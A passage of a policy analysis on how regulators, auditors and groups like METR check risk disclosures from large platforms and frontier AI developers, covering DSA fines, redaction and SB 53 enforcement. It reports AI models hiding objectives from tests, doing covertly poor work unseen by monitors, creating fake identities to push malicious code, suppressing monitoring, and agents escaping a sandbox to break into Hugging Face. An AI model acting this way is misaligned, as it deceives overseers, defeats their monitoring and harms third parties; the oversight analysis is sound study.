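Article 40 of the DSA provides another outside check by letting researchers vetted by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks or assess its safeguards. The regulator passes the request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A separate provision covers data that is already public.

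Researchers choose their own questions and can publish their methods for others to repeat. The platform doesn't pay them, and they don't have to accept its definition of "frequently". But they see only the data they asked for, while an auditor can interview engineers and read code.

During the first two rounds of audits, this check on internal data existed in the rules but not in practice. FTI found in 2024 that X had not yet received a request for vetted access. It still gave X a positive conclusion, because X had promised in writing to handle such requests the same way as its auditor's requests for information. But FTI had asked X several times for the documents behind X's risk assessment and never received them.

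A year later, KPMG found that no platform had received an access request during the audited period. The detailed rules on access took effect on 29 October 2025, after that period had ended. About half of the audits marked the duties as not applicable, while others contained conclusions on procedures that nobody had used. None of the conclusions on Article 40 was negative.

Outsiders know little about the data access that platforms have granted since, apart from the random sample of posts that LinkedIn gave the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. We know of no case in which researchers have used Article 40 data to confirm or contradict a particular statement in a risk report. The best outside challenges to the reports have drawn on the Commission's public database of moderation decisions and documents from American lawsuits.

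Researchers with vetted access could answer some of the questions the audits have left open. They could ask Meta how many European teenagers use its break reminders and whether those who do spend less time on Instagram. The 2026 audits are the first to cover a period when the detailed access rules applied, so auditors can now examine how platforms handled real requests as well as what they promised to do.

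## How far outsiders can check frontier developers' risk claims

The EU's Digital Services Act requires every very large platform to hire an auditor. California does not require this of frontier developers, because legislators dropped audits from SB 53. The developer decides whether outsiders may check its claims about a particular model, what they see, and often what they may publish. METR, a research group that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on such terms in 2026. It learned things that could not have been learned from Anthropic's reports, but had to leave most of its best evidence out of its public account.

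### Three separate checks

Suppose a developer reports that a new model gave dangerous help in two of 500 tests, and concludes that the risk of releasing it is low. An outsider could ask whether the developer ran those tests, whether it counted the failures correctly, and whether two failures in 500 justify calling the risk low.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company do what it said? | Test logs, records of safeguards in use, interviews with staff | The company and anyone it lets in |
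| Are the results right? | The model, the test questions, the answers and the grading rules | The company, though testers with access to the model can repeat some tests |
| Do the results support the conclusion? | The whole argument and the data behind it, including unfavourable results | Anyone can judge the published argument, but only the company knows what it left out |

A company can be wrong about whether its safeguards are working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its defences against chemical and biological weapons. The gap was in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous material. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so nobody could have learned of it from its previous reports.

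A developer can also report accurate results that don't support its conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of people who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the sample was too small to reveal much, and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it can do all of it.

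METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

Reviews like this do lead to corrections. METR also reviewed a revised version of the February report and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. METR (2026) had followed the same process in March for a report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

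### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". When AI helps to build its successor, outsiders have less time to notice a dangerous new ability, so Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for such acceleration.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither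 asked for nor received a chance to try them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

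METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
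| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more exceptional. METR also relied on other evidence, most of which it couldn't publish, and its team was not unanimous.

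METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 shows why a regulator shouldn't accept employees' impressions as a measure of a company's progress.

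### What readers of the August report missed

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed how much Anthropic had revealed in its 186-page risk report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could partly check for such omissions because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report.

In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

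Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate of 1.97, which is below the threshold of 2, but it would have been just as consistent with an estimate of 1.2. An official who wanted to know how close the company was to its threshold needed the estimate itself, and needed to know whether Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

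METR's headline figure and the August sentence measure different things, so the figure alone doesn't prove the sentence wrong. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its research with and without AI's help. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. The private version of the report is better evidence that the public was missing information.

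Readers also couldn't see the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change in the rate looked more likely.

Anthropic largely accepted METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own views. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed, so we can't tell how much METR's review contributed.

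### Redaction in practice

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

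Redaction is better than silent omission, since readers know roughly what is missing and that someone outside the company has seen it. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers depend on its judgment as well as its honesty. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know how METR reached that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

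METR has also worked under quite different terms. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview (METR, 2026). METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and it redacted nothing.

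The heaviest redactions came with the deepest access, so a review may have no redactions because the company showed the reviewer little worth hiding. That isn't always the reason. Four companies took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR noted no important redactions beyond those it explained in the text.

Outsiders rarely judge whether a company was right to withhold information. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published the evidence it left out of its February risk report (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR also recognises that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

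Anthropic says it made the November redactions because the details could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, since faster competitors could add to the danger, but withholding the details also benefits Anthropic commercially. The same conflict arose when Anthropic attributed a jump in the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview to human research and not to AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic calling its most direct evidence for this the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

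The case for withholding details is weaker when officials would see them in confidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted text. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from Parliament.

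### What tests of behaviour can't establish

METR relied on internal records partly because tests of the models no longer produced clear results. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on what the model could do without harder tasks (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment also drew on past trends and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic's own best tests in this area had also become too easy by August.

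In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a particular ability, or measure how biased it is, but argue that they can't show that a model has no hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective behaves normally whenever someone tests it, it leaves the same record as a model without one.

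Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. Aviation regulators also rely on tests, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers understand how aircraft fail better than how AI systems fail, and that physics limits the conditions in which aircraft operate.

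A model with a hidden objective might behave normally during tests, so passing can't prove that a model has none, but test results can still change how worried a regulator should be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and testing exposes 60 of them. The other 40 pass along with the 900 harmless models, so about 4% of the models that pass have a hidden objective, down from 10% before testing. If all 100 behave normally during tests, the figure stays at 10%. A regulator therefore needs to know how often testing would expose such a model, which a clean test record doesn't show.

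Researchers can estimate how well outsiders can check developers' risk claims by deliberately training hidden objectives into models and asking other people to find them. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such exercise, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better than a team without access to data. As they describe it, the comparison is stronger evidence for deeper access in general than for any particular tool.

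Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Besides behavioural tests, the company cites its experience with earlier models and the way it trained those covered by the report, and argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. It also warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This is more careful than claiming that a model has no hidden objectives, but outsiders can't check most of the additional evidence either.

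Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to add evidence from inside the model. They cite research on probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, which caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 10 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, a probe this good would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 100 honest ones. Investigators could review those 110 or so responses by hand instead of all 10,000, but the probe alone couldn't establish whether any given response was deceptive. They concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap, and that evaluators can't yet run all the proposed checks securely on the largest models.

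The paper is less convincing on what the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its risk assessment, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives, yet the paper places it in its worst category, for laws that presuppose access outside evaluators don't have. The act also allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although the paper says legislators dropped them. The mismatch the paper describes is real, but it is mostly between what companies conclude and what anyone can check.

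A company's account of itself can be sincere and wrong, because even its own staff may not know how its models behave. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed covertly poor work by one of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had earlier spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

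### Government testers

Governments can offer a company more secrecy than a research group that publishes its findings can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release, using access that companies give voluntarily. Seth and Sankarapu describe the evidence from this access as "overwhelmingly behavioural". Officials who can only give a model tasks face the same limits as METR did with Mythos 5.

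A company can also decline to submit a model for outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. In December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the institute tests most leading models but not all of them. The minister did not name any models it had tested or give any results.

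The two governments can publish results, as they did in late 2024 with joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It is less clear whether they could publish a finding a company wanted to keep private.

Companies have disclosed some of what outside testers found. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic, says that during an AISI test Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. It adds that AISI had found no evidence of real-world harm. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day.

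These results led to a disclosure and a repair. We know of no case in which either institute's tests led a developer to change its published judgment of how dangerous a model was. Neither AISI nor CAISI can block a release, so if one of them finds something alarming, the company decides whether to delay the model. Chinese officials, by contrast, can withhold a filing number until a company retrains its model.

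## How regulators have used the disclosures in decisions

In 2026 the European Commission fined two shopping platforms, Temu and AliExpress, over their risk assessments. The companies' reports gave officials grounds for the cases, but little evidence of how many dangerous goods shoppers were seeing. Officials got that evidence from product tests, customs records and their own checks of the platforms. In California, the Attorney General has sued OpenAI and is using the company's admissions against it.

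### Temu's assessment and the Commission's shopping

Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, sets out the stages of a DSA case. The Commission can request information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and finally decide that the company broke the law, which can lead to a fine and orders to change its conduct. Before the final decision, the company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments.

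The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and fined the company €200 million on 28 May 2026. The fine was for Temu's failure to properly assess the risk that sellers would offer dangerous goods on its platform, not for the sale of those goods. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, seriously underestimated how often shoppers would encounter illegal goods, and did not properly assess how its recommendations or promotions by affiliated influencers could spread those goods.

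An official could find the first and third faults largely by reading the assessment. The Commission needed outside evidence to show that Temu had underestimated the danger. It had an independent testing organisation buy goods on Temu as a mystery shopper. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys were dangerous because they contained illegal levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also supplied data showing that many products in the tested categories broke the rules.

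The announcement gives no percentages, and the chargers were a selection, so the results don't show what share of Temu's products is illegal. The Commission concluded only that shoppers were very likely to encounter illegal items, which can be true even if few listings are illegal. If 2% of listings were illegal and spread evenly across the site, a shopper who looked at 100 listings would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. A platform could accurately report the 2% and still leave officials with the wrong impression of how likely shoppers are to see an illegal item.

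Temu's report mattered mainly because its inadequacy was the breach. Article 34 requires a diligent assessment, so the Commission could fine Temu without proving that the company knew about any particular charger. This helps regulators because the DSA generally doesn't make a platform liable for sellers' illegal goods that it doesn't know about.

Officials seem to have learned little about the danger from the assessment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, complained that it left regulators as well as the public "in the dark" about the scale of potential harm. The Commission had the complete text, so redactions can't explain the vagueness. FTI found similar gaps when it audited X's complete assessment. These are two of the worst-rated companies, but their cases show that when a public report is vague, the complete version can be vague too.

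Temu may still have helped the investigation in ways the announcement doesn't describe. The Commission's evidence also included an interim assessment from 2025 and Temu's answers to two formal requests for information. Officials can make such requests more specific than the requirements in Article 34, and the company has to answer them.

The fine led to another self-assessment. In October the Commission accepted an action plan in which Temu promises a risk analysis tailored to its own platform and "reliable metrics" for whether its safeguards work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu will also examine the limits of its content moderation and how sellers use its features to promote illegal goods. It has until late February 2027 to produce an interim assessment.

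The phrase "reliable metrics" is vague, and Temu could nominally satisfy it with figures as uninformative as the old ones. But the Commission now has a list of topics to check the next assessment against, and it can impose periodic penalties if Temu doesn't comply with the decision.

The Commission announced its preliminary findings on Temu's safeguards only on 17 November, almost six months after it fined the company for the assessment. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, it considered the product checks and the penalties for sellers ineffective and the content moderation weak. It may be easier to prove that an assessment is thin than that a safeguard doesn't work, because officials have the whole assessment. But in the AliExpress case, the Commission decided on the assessment and the safeguards at the same time.

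### AliExpress's single number

The European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million on 20 July 2026 for poorly assessing the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods and for failing to reduce it (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Commission criticised AliExpress for relying on a single quantitative indicator in its assessment. According to the longer text of the announcement, *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, that indicator didn't adequately measure how well moderation kept illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in a similar form.

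The Commission didn't name the indicator, but a hypothetical marketplace shows how this can happen. Suppose the site has 40,000 illegal listings. Its software flags 10,000 of them and moderators remove 9,800, so the company reports that it removes 98% of the illegal listings it detects. That figure is accurate, but the company has removed only 24.5% of the illegal listings on the site. If sellers then put 5,000 of the removed products back on sale with new pictures, the number of illegal listings has fallen by 12%.

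The Commission also found that AliExpress had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal products, and hadn't realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload. The Commission's own tests of the site showed that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products to shoppers before removing them.

The findings on AliExpress show that a risk report could list a platform's safeguards accurately and still give officials a false idea of how well they protect shoppers. AliExpress had a policy of penalising sellers of illegal goods, but penalised shops stayed active. It required authorisation from sellers of branded goods, but understaffed the system, and sellers easily got round it. It checked whether products met legal requirements, but some sellers deliberately miscategorised them to face looser rules.

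PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports that the decision to fine AliExpress drew on the company's assessments from 2023 and 2024, its answers to two formal requests for information, material from third parties and the Commission's own investigation. AliExpress's auditor declined to give an opinion on the risk duties in the first round, so it did not help the Commission reach its decision.

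AliExpress's assessment was therefore more useful than Temu's in one respect, because officials could test and reject its claim about how well the company's moderation worked. AliExpress had also broken the duty to reduce the risk, so its larger fine doesn't mean that the Commission punishes precise claims more heavily.

AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said it invests substantial resources in assessing risk and protecting consumers (Jahangir, 2026, *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*). The company may well have spent a lot, but this doesn't answer the complaint that it measured the wrong thing. The Commission did treat the newness of the DSA as a mitigating factor. The €550 million fine was below the legal maximum of 6% of worldwide turnover. It would have been the maximum for a company with a turnover of about €9.2 billion.

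The same investigation had already led to better checks on some of AliExpress's other work. In June 2025 the company made binding commitments on matters such as how users report illegal products and how it explains its recommendations. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, a dedicated team must check whether these measures work and feed the results into the company's regular risk assessments. An independent trustee receives regular reports from AliExpress and reports to the Commission every year. Breaking a commitment breaches the DSA, so the Commission doesn't have to prove again that the measure was necessary.

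### The fine on X

The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, against X, without having to judge the company's risk assessment. PPC Land reports that the €120 million penalty was for transparency violations, including a deceptive verification system and an inadequate archive of advertisements. Officials and researchers can examine an advertising archive directly, without relying on what X writes about its own risks.

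| Company | Case opened | Fined | Time taken | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | December 2025, €120 million | 24 months | Transparency duties |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026, €200 million | 19 months | Risk assessment |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026, €550 million | 28 months | Risk assessment and safeguards |

The Commission was also investigating X's handling of systemic risk, but that part of the case was still open when it issued the fine. The Temu case also concerned risk duties and was the quickest of the three, so the speed of enforcement probably depends more on the kind of risk than on the kind of duty. A laboratory can test whether a charger meets a legal safety standard, and officials can then compare the result with what the platform wrote. They have no equivalent test for whether a video feed has harmed a teenager's mental health.

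All three cases moved slowly compared with how quickly the products involved can change. The Commission fined Temu in 2026 over an assessment from 2024, and a platform can redesign its recommendations several times in two years. The Commission calculated AliExpress's fine on infringements that lasted until at least June 2025.

### Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission issued preliminary findings in several of its other cases in 2026. These are provisional, and each company can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether there was a breach.

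Two of the findings concern addictive design. In February the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users' well-being (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it reached a similar preliminary view of Meta and added that the company had failed to consider certain design features (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

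The Knight-Georgetown Institute had made much the same complaint about other platforms' published reports. The Commission, which has the complete reports, reached a similar conclusion about Meta and TikTok. This makes the institute's criticism more credible, although such critics may also have influenced officials.

The TikTok findings of 6 November address a more specific mechanism. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026), the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The findings cover both the assessment of this risk and the safeguards against it. An outsider could observe this pattern by setting up accounts and watching one kind of video, but would find it much harder to show how the videos affected a vulnerable viewer.

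In April the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 incomplete and arbitrary, as Digital Watch's *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access* reports. Meta's minimum age is 13, but children can get past it by entering a false date of birth. The tool for reporting underage users is also hard to use, and reports often lead to no effective action. Officials could test the age check by trying to open an account with a false date of birth. To learn how many children had got past it, and what happened to them, they would need data from Meta or from the children.

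The annual reports were most useful in the case about scam advertisements. On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of these advertisements or taken effective measures against them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk was identified and remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission treated this as a sign that the company had not learned from experience.

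The series of reports showed that Meta had known about the problem for years, whereas the first report alone could show only that it knew. This is a practical reason to require regular reports even when each one adds little to the last.

The Commission still needed other sources to show how large the problem was and what Meta had missed. It used public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints from regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria. It found that millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. It also faulted Meta for not sufficiently assessing scammers' recurring tactics, such as using AI-generated or manipulated material to make a public figure seem to recommend an investment.

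As this case illustrates, a platform that reports the same serious risk every year helps the Commission show that the platform's safeguards have failed. The platform can't safely leave the risk out, because the DSA also requires it to identify risks. But it could change its categories or scoring so that the risk seems to shrink. Companies already change their methods often enough that this would be hard to detect, so officials would need to ask for the old and new scores side by side.

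Some lawyers object to how the Commission uses preliminary findings. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality and function of the July findings against Meta. When the Commission announced them, it said it wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce real screen-time breaks and base its recommendations less on engagement. Publishing such a list puts pressure on a company before it has replied. If Meta changes its products at that stage, users may benefit sooner, but nobody will learn whether its original assessment broke the law.

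The published cases are also a poor guide to how useful good assessments are, because they involve companies that officials suspected of breaking the law. If officials leave a company alone because of a thorough report, or use the report to decide which platform to examine first, they have no reason to announce it.

### The European Board's yearly summaries

Officials also use the risk reports outside individual cases. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must work with the Commission to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and good ways to reduce them. Under Article 35, the Board can use the platforms' reports and other sources, such as researchers' findings. It published its first yearly report in November 2025 and its second in July 2026.

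A summary can be useful to officials who supervise more than 20 services. If most video platforms report that criminals are recruiting minors and one doesn't mention it, officials can ask that platform why. They can also see which safeguards several companies have tried.

But a summary of self-assessments repeats their errors. For example, adding Temu's underestimate to other shopping sites' figures would not have corrected it. The number of companies that mention a risk is also a weak measure of its importance, since they may mention it because the law lists it.

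In a critique for the Humboldt Institute, a Berlin research centre, Watolla found the first report largely descriptive. The objection is fair, because the report is supposed to assess risks, not just list them. The Board could have done more with the same material, for example by pointing out where companies described similar safeguards but only one gave results. It would have needed outside evidence to judge whether those results were right.

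### What California receives from developers

The incident reports that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are potentially more useful than their summaries of risk from internal use, because they concern something that has already happened. But SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
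- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A serious event can fall outside all four situations. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, the first three don't apply. Whether the fourth applies depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to provoke, and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk.

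The developer has to answer these questions first, because the office normally depends on it to report incidents. The statute also lets members of the public report them, and in this case Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in. But when a model evades a developer's internal monitoring, people outside the company may not notice, so officials rely most on the developer for the kind of incident that is hardest to define.

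Starting in 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the public will see only combined, anonymous information. The reports could show whether incidents are becoming more common. But because there are only a handful of large developers, even a precise total will be hard to interpret. Five incidents could come from one company with a serious problem or from five companies that each reported a minor one. A careful company may also report more incidents than a careless one.

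### A complaint about ambiguous wording

An early complaint under SB 53 shows how hard enforcing a framework can be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself.

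OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could pursue a goal on its own for a long time. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability.

Under the Midas Project's reading, officials would need to determine how OpenAI classified the model and which safeguards it had in place. They would also need to determine how autonomous the model was if they adopted OpenAI's reading, which is much harder because the framework set no threshold for long-range autonomy and OpenAI ran the tests. The ambiguous phrase therefore made OpenAI's own judgment part of the standard for judging its compliance.

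The Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its classification of the model. A court can decide what an ambiguous sentence means, as courts regularly do with contracts. But only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, so the group couldn't ask a court to settle the question.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes his two main accusations: that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance under state law, and that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive.

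These accusations don't depend on whether OpenAI followed its safety framework, so Bonta could pursue them even if its promises were all too vague to violate. Beyond the penalties in SB 53, he is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and to make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

The suit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI itself announced the break-in on 21 July and said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Bonta also cites the company's report in early October that agents working inside it were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

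Bonta presents OpenAI's promises as the deception and its later admissions as evidence that the promises were untrue. He can point to this contradiction without first testing a model or inspecting the company's computers. A framework written in general terms can be useful in such a case, because a court may consider the impression it gave as well as whether the company broke an exact rule.

These are still allegations. An admission that agents could disable monitoring doesn't establish that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable, or that the company knew about the weakness when it made its promises. The state will also need to show that the missing safeguards led to the break-in, which is the central claim in CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). It may need internal records to do so, and it can seek them through the lawsuit.

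OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, the safeguards it had strengthened, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the break-in one of "80 known incidents". That number would be more informative if we knew how serious the incidents were and how many incidents other developers had found when they looked equally hard.

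Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, companies need the promise of a lower penalty to confess, and nothing in Boone's account suggests that OpenAI received leniency for its openness. OpenAI had less to lose by announcing the break-in, because Hugging Face could have exposed it anyway. But outsiders would have struggled to discover the monitoring problem that OpenAI admitted. If the suit makes developers keep quiet about such weaknesses, California will lose information it has few other ways to get.

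The state can't promise never to use such admissions, because a company could then avoid responsibility for any failure by reporting it. The state could instead impose a smaller penalty when a company discloses a failure promptly, and still make the company fix the problem. Once this case is decided, other developers will have a better idea of what penalties they risk by disclosing failures.

### The AI Office's powers

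The European Commission's AI Office can make better use of developers' disclosures than California's officials can, because it sees the full frameworks and model reports. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer that answers a formal request with incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. If OpenAI's full framework doesn't specify how many serious flaws count as "many" in its top tier for cyberattacks, officials can ask for a number and then test the model.

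Temu's case took 19 months, which is a rough guide to how long a formal case against an AI developer might take. If the Commission had opened one in August 2026, it would reach a decision in March 2028 at the same pace. Developers replace their leading models much faster than that, so the model under investigation would probably be obsolete.

Officials can act sooner by asking a developer to explain a test result or strengthen a safeguard while it is still preparing a release. These exchanges are usually confidential, and a company that agrees to a change may never appear in a published decision. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the AI Office is making good use of a model report or has even read it.

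## Which design changes would make the disclosures more useful

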